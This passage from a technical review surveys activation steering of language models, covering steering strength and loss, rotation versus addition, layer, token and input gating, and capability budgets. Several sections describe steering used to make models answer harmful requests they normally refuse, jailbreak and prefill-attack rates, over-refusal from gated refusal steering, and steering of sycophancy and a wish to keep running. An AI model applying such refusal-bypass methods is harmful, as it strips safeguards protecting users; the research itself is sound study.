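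The total probability p of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest in between, as the last row of the table shows. Its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. That rate is always positive, so p never falls.

### Loss near zero strength

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Near α = 0,

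increase in loss ≈ α² · (variance of M) / 2

The variance is taken over possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities, and then averaged over contexts. If the model fits its data perfectly, the increase in loss equals the KL divergence, so the formula follows from the earlier calculation for bounded biases.

In the example, the variance is 0.48. The formula gives an increase of 0.060 nats at α = 0.5 and 0.24 nats at α = 1, while the exact increases are 0.066 and 0.29 nats. Halving a small strength therefore removes about three quarters of the increase.

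### Very large strengths

The loss keeps growing as α increases in the simplified model, but it levels off in a transformer, because normalisation repeatedly rescales the activations to a standard size.

Steering adds α · v to the original activation, and the later layers then add their own outputs to the residual stream. Each of those layers normalises its input, so its output stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually α · v is far larger than everything else in the sum. The final normalisation rescales the sum to standard size, which leaves only the direction of v, so the model produces the same logits for every prompt.

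At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under "joy" steering included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter", and those under "evil" steering included "terror" and "murderous". These words fit the concept but are unrelated to the prompt. If a developer steers every position this strongly, greedy decoding repeats one token.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered 11 models towards 12 concepts. The models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. They measured loss on one million tokens of web text. In all the models, the loss was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flattened out at large strengths, as the theory predicts.

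Steering middle or late layers also raised and lowered the probabilities of individual tokens as predicted. With steering at early layers, the tokens that came to dominate were often unrelated to the concept.

The S-shaped curve held less reliably. The researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and used a language model to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent on Llama 2. Some rose, dipped and rose again. In one of these cases, the judge had treated words like "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and clearer instructions removed most of the early rise.

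The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A high score on this curve can therefore come from useless text.

### Does steering always do harm?

Weak steering can reduce a real model's loss, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the formula and the loss measurements that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". Their conclusion holds for a model that has fitted its data perfectly, because its loss is already as low as possible and any change makes it worse. For an imperfect model, Chlon and Huang's formula for biases implies that weak steering reduces the loss if M is higher on average for the true tokens than for the model's predictions. If the difference is 0.1 and the variance is 0.5, the loss is lowest at α = 0.2, where it has fallen by 0.01 nats, and it exceeds its original value only beyond α =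 0.4. An improvement this small would be hard to see on a curve that covers strengths up to 200.

Average loss can also rise while answers on one task improve. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a difference-of-means vector to make better use of the context it is given. The KL divergence at the steered position was 0.019 at α = 10, 0.076 at 20, 0.170 at 30 and 0.303 at 40. These figures are almost exactly proportional to α², so the quadratic rule fits well over this range. Random vectors of matched size moved the predictions a little more than half as far, so much of the disturbance would occur whatever the vector's direction.

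At α = 20, steering helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, but this drop is about one standard error and could be chance. Accuracy on questions without supporting text stayed close to its original 31.6% up to α = 25, then fell to 28.2% at α = 40. Yang and colleagues also report some improvements at low strengths.

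### Benchmark accuracy and usable strengths

Researchers often use MMLU to check whether persona vectors and similar interventions damage a model. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards "evil", using vectors built with a method modelled on persona vectors, MMLU accuracy fell as the steering strength α increased. The loss can be small within the range that researchers use. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steered models along directions related to moral reasoning, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points across eleven strengths.

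Multiple-choice accuracy can fail to reflect damage to free text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early test of difference-of-means steering in which MMLU accuracy fell by only a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1, while large strengths made open-ended answers worse.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at the same level of coherence, measuring how strongly each of a set of persona traits showed once steering had brought the coherence score to 80. Difference-of-means vectors reached trait scores of 46.1 on one model, 49.8 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 74.8 on a Qwen model. On the Llama, learned vectors at a constant strength reached up to 89.0, and strengths that varied from token to token reached 99.1. On the Qwen model, learned vectors at a constant strength did no better than the difference of means. The amount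 of steering a model can take before its text becomes less coherent thus depends on the vector as well as on the steering strength α.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early measurement of the usable range of steering strengths. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features rather than differences of means. Features are directions in the model's residual stream that a separate network had found and that correspond to recognisable topics. The researchers used 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

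MMLU accuracy fell little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, and a test of medical questions gave similar results. The range was the same for all 29 features tested, which surprised the researchers. However, the model has millions of features, and sampling only ten answers per question made small losses hard to detect.

Staying within this range protected benchmark accuracy but did not prevent other side effects. Raising the steering strength of a feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 also raised a measure of age bias by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

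More recent results show that the damage depends heavily on the behaviour. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) used an automatic method to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through its features. The model's MMLU accuracy was 66.1% without steering. Steering towards concise or persuasive answers lowered it to about 61%, but "educational" steering lowered it to 24.7%, no better than guessing. On a 70-billion-parameter model, "educational" steering left accuracy at 62.0%, while "motivational" steering cut it to 36.3%. A strength that is safe for one behaviour or model may not be safe for another, which is why *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selects strengths under a set limit on lost accuracy.

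### Strength relative to the activation

The values of α in these experiments run from 1 to 200, but they don't share a scale. For an unscaled difference of means, α = 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages. If a researcher first scales the vector to length 1, α is the distance moved. The same distance is also a larger proportional change for a short activation than for a long one.

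Adding α times a vector v of length 1 to an activation h changes its length by the factor

new length / old length = √(1 + (2α · ⟨v, h⟩ + α²) / length(h)²)

where ⟨v, h⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose h has length 20 and is at right angles to v. Adding 10 · v makes it 12% longer and turns it by 27 degrees. If h has length 100, the same addition makes it 0.5% longer and turns it by 6 degrees. Because the next layer normalises its input, the angle largely determines what that layer receives.

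One remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the activation's usual length. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets α at each layer to a common number times a scale measured for that layer. This works best when activations at a layer have similar lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that lengths are usually similar in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma. The activation at a prompt's first token also often differs in length from the rest.

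### Turning without lengthening

Another approach is to control the angle directly. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate each activation straight towards the steering vector. If θ is the angle between them and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, then

new direction = (sin((1 − t)θ) · old direction + sin(tθ) · v) / sin θ

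The method then restores the activation's original length. You et al. argue that large additions push activations to lengths the model rarely encounters, and that truthfulness depends on direction. As evidence, they report that the average activation length for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer of a Llama model. Aparin and Gaintseva found similar evidence for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Simple classifiers worked about as well on activations scaled to equal length as on the originals, but performed close to chance when given only the length.

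Rotation outperformed addition in the main tests by You et al. On questions that invite common misconceptions, rotation raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's multiple-choice accuracy from 34.2% to 50.0%, while addition raised it to 36.0%. A combined score for truthful and informative free answers rose from 48.2 to 54.6 with rotation and to 49.7 with addition. On a Qwen model, rotation raised that score from 74.4 to 77.8, but addition lowered it to 68.0. Rotation also raised the Llama model's MMLU accuracy from 60.6% to 62.1%.

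Strong rotation still ruined free text. You and colleagues varied the strength on the base version of the Llama model, without its chat training:

| Rotation strength | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful free answers | Informative free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% |

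At full strength, nearly all the free-text answers were truthful, but few contained useful information. Multiple-choice accuracy kept rising up to full strength, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have chosen the worst setting for free text.

Fixing the length can't prevent this, because at t = 1 the formula makes the new direction v, whatever the activation was before. The steered position then loses its own information, just as it does when α is very large. Rotation still has the advantage of keeping the stream at its usual length, so later layers can add information from other positions that a very large α · v would drown out.

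The drawback of keeping the length fixed is that rotation shrinks the part of an activation at right angles to v, which carries most of the other information. Addition leaves that part unchanged. An activation that starts at right angles to v and rotates 45° towards it keeps only 71% of that part. Aparin and Gaintseva tested almost the same final angle and found that making the rotated activation 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 points.

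Preserving what was already in the activation could explain part of this result, and Aparin and Gaintseva suggest something similar. It can't explain all of it, because restoring the original length after addition made little difference when they used one fixed strength for all tokens.

*GGSS* (2026) compared addition with rotation for reducing social bias in models that take images, and found no clear difference on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. On the 12-billion-parameter Pixtral, addition lowered accuracy on a general image-understanding test by 6.3 points, while rotation preserved it. At a high strength, addition raised measured bias to about nine times its original level. Adding the vector and then restoring the activation's original length made 72 of 80 responses unreadable. Rotation caused neither the rise in bias nor the unreadable responses in any of the paper's runs.

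## Choosing the layers, tokens and inputs to change

A developer can limit side effects by intervening at fewer layers, on fewer tokens or for fewer inputs. The effect of choosing a particular layer depends on whether the method reads from that layer or changes it. DoLa, a contrastive method, reads an early layer's prediction and subtracts it from the final one. The model still calculates its base distribution, so a plausibility constraint can use it to rule out bad tokens. Activation steering changes a layer's output and therefore the input to every later layer, so the developer can get the base distribution only by also running the model without steering. Steering only at well-chosen layers, tokens and inputs can prevent most of the damage, but the rules for deciding when to steer are sometimes wrong.

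### Reading an early layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use the model's own early layers as the amateur. They argue that a model adds factual knowledge in its later layers. In their illustration, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has about the same probability at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones. DoLa chooses each token as follows:

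1. Apply the model's final vocabulary matrix to the residual stream after each candidate early layer. This gives a next-token prediction for each of those layers.
2. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each early prediction and the final one, and pick the early layer with the largest divergence.
3. Discard tokens whose final probability is less than 0.1 times that of the top token.
4. Score each remaining token by ln(final probability) − ln(early probability), and apply the softmax.
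5. Lower the scores of tokens that the text already contains, using a repetition penalty of 1.2. Without this step, the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences.

The researchers use validation questions to choose one part of the network, such as the upper half, and its even-numbered layers become the candidates. They pick the candidate that differs most from the final layer because a large divergence suggests that the model is still adding information. When a LLaMA model answered a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate, the divergence stayed high until the last layers for the name and the year. For words like "was" and "the", it was very small by the middle layers.

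Like the original contrastive decoding score, DoLa's amounts to a contrast of infinite strength. Some invented probabilities show what this can do:

| Question and token | Final layer | Early layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Washington State: "Seattle" | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Capital of Washington State: "Olympia" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Capital of France: "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
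| Capital of France: "Lyon" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

DoLa corrects the first answer but makes the second one wrong. "Lyon" just passes the plausibility threshold of 0.08, and it is chosen over "Paris" because the model already predicted "Paris" in the early layer.

The method mostly helped the original LLaMA models. For the 65-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of free-form answers that were both truthful and informative from 34.8% to 49.2% on questions that invite misconceptions, and raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 51.2% to 54.0%. The multiple-choice results were less clear. A score that considers all the true and false options together rose from 46.9 to 64.6, but the share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first rose only from 30.8% to 31.1%.

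### Weaker results on newer models

*Steering off Course* (2025) found that part of DoLa's multiple-choice gain came from how answers were scored. Using DoLa's normalised probabilities instead of the raw differences made the gain on the first LLaMA models much smaller, though still substantial. On every other model tested except Pythia, most improvements were not significant, and some scores fell slightly on Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. Changing the candidate layers or the plausibility threshold made little difference.

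*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) found that DoLa lowered all nine scores measured on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 65.3% to 61.4%, and the score on conversational questions about a passage fell from 67.4 to 62.9. The paper was introducing a competing method, so its settings for DoLa may not have been the best ones.

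*Steering off Course* suggests that DoLa's main assumption is wrong. If a model starts to favour answers only at particular layers, the layers before that point contain little information about which answer is right. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), DoLa didn't raise the share of problems that the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The paper offers a related explanation, which is that the entropy of the model's predictions falls sharply in the early layers and then fluctuates instead of developing steadily. But three other decoding methods also didn't raise this share, so the problem may not be specific to DoLa.

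*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's formula but uses attention to choose the early layer. The LoopCD experiments suggested that this can help only if some early layer makes informative mistakes.

### Choosing attention heads

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) writes to a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. It starts with questions and answers labelled as true or false. For each head, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. They then steer the heads with the most accurate probes:

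new head output = old output + α · σ · direction

The direction points from false answers towards true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The strength α is therefore relative to each head's usual variation, which makes it easier to use one value for all the chosen heads.

The researchers tried different combinations of strength and number of heads. Stronger settings made answers more truthful but moved the predictions further from the base model's. Very strong settings made the answers less useful, just as strong rotation did.

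In the results Chuang and colleagues list for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this method raised the share of truthful answers from 30.4% to 49.1%, and the share that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 43.5%. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 25.6% to 25.9%. In the layer-skipping paper, the method lowered eight of the nine scores on the newer Llama 3 model, including trivia accuracy, which fell from 71.6% to 67.4%.

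An accurate probe shows that a head's output contains information about truth, but not that later layers use that information to produce an answer. Intervening on a head may therefore work poorly even when a probe on its output is accurate.

### Steering layers that separate two kinds of prompt

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a simple rule to choose layers. They record activations for 416 harmful and 416 harmless prompts, and find one direction that separates the two groups consistently across the network. At each layer, they measure the average position of each group along this direction, and steer only if

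harmful average · harmless average < 0

The averages must therefore lie on opposite sides of zero. A layer with averages of 3 and −2 qualifies, but one with averages of 6 and 1 doesn't, even though both gaps are 5. In the Qwen model they examined, the two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated most clearly in the middle ones.

At the chosen layers, the method rotates activations without changing their length. Dang and Ngo prove that the usual implementation of Angular Steering, the earlier rotation method, can change that length. They compared the methods on eight models by steering each model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of 100 questions each, with each method set to the angle that best overcame refusals.

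| Model | No steering | Angular Steering | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.6% | 8.2% | 35.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.4% | 0.2% | 59.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 58.0% |

Selective Steering preserved accuracy without weakening the intervention. With it, Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers to 82.7% of the test prompts, compared with 74.0% with the adaptive method and none with ordinary Angular Steering. Dang and Ngo also measured perplexity at every 10 degrees of rotation. Perplexity never exceeded their limit of 2.0 with Selective Steering, but it often did with both older methods, especially on small models.

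The method changes both the choice of layers and the rotation formula, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Dang and Ngo report that removing either one caused severe damage.

However, steering every layer isn't always harmful. *Steer Like the LLM* trained a separate vector for each layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, optimising them together to make the activations resemble those a prompt produces. At a coherence score of 80, steering all layers gave a trait score of 98.9, compared with 79.3 for the best constant vector at a single layer. The damage Dang and Ngo found may come from using the same direction at layers where it has little meaning.

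### Steering only some inputs

A gate is a rule that turns steering on for some inputs and leaves it off for others. Its effect follows from the earlier formula for lost and gained answers. If a is the model's original accuracy,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · t · share fixed − a · f · share broken

Here t is the share of wrong answers that trigger the gate, and f is the share of right answers that trigger it. The other two terms are the shares of steered answers that steering fixes and breaks. A wrong answer stays unchanged if it doesn't trigger the gate, while steering may break a right answer that does.

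Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and steering fixes half of its wrong answers and breaks a tenth of its right ones. Steering every input lowers accuracy by 4 points. If a gate limits steering to 80% of the inputs the model gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right, accuracy instead rises by 3.1 points.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a gate called CAST. It uses a condition vector to recognise a type of prompt, such as a harmful request, and a separate behaviour vector to make the model refuse. CAST adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity between the prompt's activation and the condition vector falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The paper warns that results are highly sensitive to such settings, and that a poor behaviour vector may fail to produce a refusal even when the gate triggers correctly.

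In October 2026, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues tested CAST in *PatchBench* on prompts where it is most likely to make mistakes. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They then wrote 19 harmful variants of each, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

| Model and steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | MMLU accuracy |
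|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every input | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 32.2% | 99.2% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B, every input | 89.9% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B, CAST | 67.5% | 91.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, every input | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
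| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

CAST did less harm than steering every input, but it also stopped fewer harmful answers. On the Llama model, MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 2.9% to 29.2%. MMLU questions are not much like requests for weapons or malware, so they probably rarely triggered the gate. A general benchmark can therefore miss damage that mainly affects prompts close to the gate's threshold.

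The false refusals on Llama came mostly from harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one. On Gemma, words shared with a harmful prompt caused more of them. Both patterns suggest that the gate responded to the form of a request as well as its intent.

### Steering only some tokens

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for when to steer a model away from toxic language. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into recognisable features, to find directions linked to toxicity. Constant steering subtracts such a direction at every token. Per-input steering subtracts it throughout a text if any token activates the corresponding feature above 10% of its maximum. Per-token steering subtracts it only at the tokens that activate the feature.

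On GPT-2 Small, constant steering made almost all outputs incoherent at strengths of 1.5 or more. The two gated methods largely preserved fluency at every strength tested, up to 2.5, but removed less toxicity. Per-token steering removed the least, perhaps because a model chooses a toxic word while processing the token before it, and that token may not activate the feature. Constant steering at one layer brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, but incoherent text may contain little that a toxicity scorer can detect.

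The same strengths reduced Gemma 2 2B's fluency much less. It stayed close to normal in most settings, although per-input steering at a strength of 2.5 produced noticeably more incoherent text at one layer. The gated methods removed nearly as much toxicity as constant steering. The difference between the models could come from their size or the type of sparse autoencoder, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

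Benchmark accuracy hardly reflected the collapse of GPT-2's text. With constant steering at a strength of 2.5, the largest drop on seven tests was about 6%. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but had trouble finding replacement words. Another possible reason for the small drop is that a model this small already scores close to chance on some of these tests, so it has little accuracy to lose.

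Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, isolate the choice of tokens by fixing how many tokens each gate may steer. Their simpler gate steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the desired behaviour. Another, called CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account:

probability of steering = base rate + κ₁ · current shortfall + κ₂ · average recent shortfall

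The shortfall is the gap between the target and actual levels of alignment. CLABS steers more when a text drifts from the target for several tokens than after a single dip.

When Gemma 2 2B answered ordinary instructions, steering it away from toxicity at every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2.

| Tokens steered | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
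| Tokens where the model is most uncertain | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Least aligned tokens | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Steering 80% of tokens with CLABS raised perplexity by 3.5, while steering all of them raised it by 18.2. This suggests that most of the increase came from steering tokens that were already well aligned. Choosing uncertain tokens, as minimal test-time intervention does for guidance, worked only slightly better than choosing at random.

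When steering text to be fearful or sad, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect while steering about half the tokens, so the gates didn't preserve fluency simply by having less effect. However, the perplexity figures come from the toxicity test, so they don't show how fluent the emotional text was.

### Learning a strength for each token

The token-by-token method in *Steer Like the LLM*, called prompt steering replacement (PSR), learns from prompts instead of looking for faults. Its researchers compared a model's activations with and without a prompt that asks for some behaviour. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all. PSR imitates this pattern with

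new activation = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

where w, b and v are learned. A token gets no steering if w · h + b is zero or negative, and more steering as the value rises.

PSR did much better than a constant vector at making models follow formatting instructions. Steering one layer of Gemma 2 9B with PSR raised the share of instructions followed from 11.4% to 66.1%, while a constant vector raised it only to 13.4%. With PSR, the coherence score fell only from 96.6 to 95.5. The experiment fixed α at 1 for both methods, so the constant vector may have been too weak.

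PSR has limits. Asking for the format in the prompt worked for 85.7% of instructions. A single steering direction couldn't reproduce the effect of some prompts, and PSR doesn't handle details such as how many sections to write. Varying the strength by token also adds little when steering covers every layer. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, PSR at all layers scored 98.6 for persona traits, compared with 98.9 for constant vectors.

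### Choosing entries within an activation

Even when a gate selects the right token, adding the full steering vector changes every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two further gates that decide which numbers to change:

new activation = h + α · g · (separability gate × posterior gate × v)

Here g is a token gate such as CAST, and the multiplication in brackets applies to each number separately.

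Fereidouni and colleagues fix the separability gate in advance. For each position in the activation, they measure how often a random undesired example has a higher value than a random desired one. A result near 50% means that the position doesn't distinguish the two kinds of example. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep positions where the result is below about 39% or above about 61%.

The posterior gate models the desired and undesired examples at each position as two bell curves. It steers the position only if the current value is more likely under the undesired curve. For example, if the curves are equally wide, with a desired average of 0 and an undesired average of 2, the gate steers only values above 1.

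They compared methods under a capability budget that allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the average probability of the right MMLU answer to fall by at most 3%. On Gemma 3 4B, the lowest share of toxic continuations within the budget was:

| Method | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% |
| CAST | 3.70% |
| CAST with both new gates | 2.14% |
| DSAS, which scales steering using a probe | 3.52% |
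| DSAS with the separability gate | 2.06% |
| DSAS with the posterior gate | 1.26% |
| DSAS with both | 0.48% |

Selecting positions allowed stronger control for the same limit on damage. The posterior gate accounted for most of the gain across the tests, and adding the separability gate didn't always help. For example, on Qwen 3 1.7B with DSAS, the posterior gate alone reached 1.86%, compared with 2.32% for both gates.

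The posterior gate gives desired and undesired behaviour equal prior probability. Undesired behaviour is rarer in most real use, so the gate steers too readily. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the prior probability of undesired behaviour when most inputs are harmless, but they didn't test this.

### Reducing the harm from false triggers

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a gate on Llama 2 7B Chat. They steered the model towards refusing harmful requests and scored its helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. One gate, a probe on the model's own activations, wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench requests as unsafe. The other, a separate safety model called Llama Guard 2, flagged none.

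Steering every input at a strength of 0.5 lowered the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 20.3% to 19.3%, but it also lowered the helpfulness score from 6.53 to 6.05. Using Llama Guard 2 to select which inputs to steer restored helpfulness to 6.53, but the jailbreak success rate rose to 20.0%, which removed most of the already small reduction.

Stickland and colleagues also trained the model to tolerate steering, using a method they call KL-then-steer. Unlike the other methods here, it changes the model's weights. During training, they added randomly chosen steering vectors for concepts such as crime and anger while the model processed ordinary requests. They adjusted the weights to minimise the KL divergence between the steered predictions and those of the original, unsteered model. On one batch in eight, they added no vector, which helps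 preserve the model's normal performance.

Stickland and colleagues argue that steering still works on jailbreaks after this training, rather than becoming ineffective everywhere, because jailbreaks don't look like the ordinary requests in the training data. They also tested a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | Helpfulness |
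|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After training | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After training | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After training | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.5, training prevented most of the loss in helpfulness. At 0.75, it recovered only about a quarter of the loss, and the attack rates were the same as for the original model.

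The paper's headline result is a 44% reduction in jailbreaks with helpfulness almost unchanged, but no setting in its tables shows that combination. The closest setting combines separate fine-tuning on refusals with very light steering. It lowered the jailbreak rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of one third, with a helpfulness score of 6.30. The fine-tuning alone already lowered the rate to 14.3%, with a score of 6.43.

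A vector against sycophancy (here, choosing whatever answer the user suggests) also worked better on the trained model, even though its training hadn't targeted sycophancy. At a strength of 1, the original model chose the suggested answer 41% of the time, down from 71% without steering, and was right 37% of the time. The trained model chose the suggested answer 35% of the time and was right 41% of the time.

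Training reduces the harm from steering an input unnecessarily, but it can't help when the classifier misses an input that should be steered. When Stickland and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to decide when to steer the trained model, at a steering strength of 0.5, helpfulness was 6.63, the same as without steering. The jailbreak rate was 19.2%, compared with 17.7% when they steered every input.

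## Choosing a steering strength under a limit on capability loss

After choosing which layers, tokens and inputs to steer, researchers can use a capability budget to choose the steering strength. The budget caps how much accuracy the model may lose. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj (November 2026) chose strengths this way and then tested them on new questions. With a budget of 3 percentage points, most settings stayed within the limit on those questions, but on average they damaged abilities that the budget didn't cover. Other researchers limit how much the output distribution changes, which catches different kinds of damage.

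### Picking the layer, then the strength

Raj used difference-of-means vectors to strengthen and weaken seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama models, a Mistral and a Qwen). The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, expressing a wish to keep running, preferring immediate rewards and cooperating with other AI systems. This gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Each test question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The behavioural score B is the average probability of that answer, counting only the two options.

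The layer depends on behaviour alone:

1. Steer every layer in turn at strengths of 1 and −1, and find the layer where B differs most between the two.
2. Test a window of nine layers centred on that one, at nine strengths from −2 to 2.
3. For each of these layers, add the largest rise in B to the largest fall, and keep the layer with the highest total.

The strength depends on three benchmarks as well: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Let L be the 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy for one benchmark. Then

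capability margin C(α) = the lowest of the three values of L at strength α

α is feasible if C(α) ≥ −ε

where the budget ε is 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. The procedure picks the feasible strength that moves B furthest in the intended direction. Zero is always an option, so the model stays unsteered if no other feasible strength helps.

Raj then fixed each setting and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if the lower bound on its behavioural gain was above zero and the losses on all three benchmarks stayed within the limit on capability loss. If a setting failed, Raj could not choose another. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) had earlier used a similar design, with one fixed strength per steering method and additional stress tests.

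### A feasible strength and an infeasible one

Suppose steering has these effects, with the lower bounds in percentage points:

| Strength | Gain in B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | −3.6 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

With a 3-point limit on capability loss, the procedure selects a strength of 1.0, because a strength of 1.5 exceeds the limit on MMLU. With a 5-point limit, it selects 1.5. With a 1-point limit, it leaves the model unsteered, because even a strength of 0.5 exceeds the limit on ARC-Challenge.

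A strength can fail even if the measured loss is within the budget. Raj calculates the bounds by resampling the questions 10,000 times, but for n questions a good approximation is

L ≈ (fixed − broken) / n − 1.96 · √(fixed + broken) / n

If steering makes 90 of 1,500 answers wrong and corrects 60 others, accuracy falls by 2.0 points. Subtracting a further 1.6 points for uncertainty gives the −3.6 in the table.

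Under the same formula, a 1-point budget is strict. If steering breaks 30 answers and fixes 30 others, accuracy is unchanged, but the bound is −1.01 points, so the strength fails. A 3-point budget would allow steering to break 260 of the 1,500 answers as long as it fixed another 260. The budget therefore limits the net loss of accuracy and only loosely limits how many correct answers become wrong.

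### What held up on new questions

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects carried over to new questions. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the average gain in B was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended, but only 9 stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks.

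Some of those failures may not reflect real damage. Raj points out that the confidence bounds are conservative at 1 point. Selection also favours strengths that passed the first test partly by luck. The new ARC-Challenge set has fewer questions than the selection set (1,172 versus 1,418), so the same rates of broken and fixed answers produce a wider interval.

The best layers were in the middle of the network for three of the models (layers 11 to 16 of 32) and later for Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28). These layers were chosen without considering capability, so another layer might give a similar behavioural gain with less capability loss.

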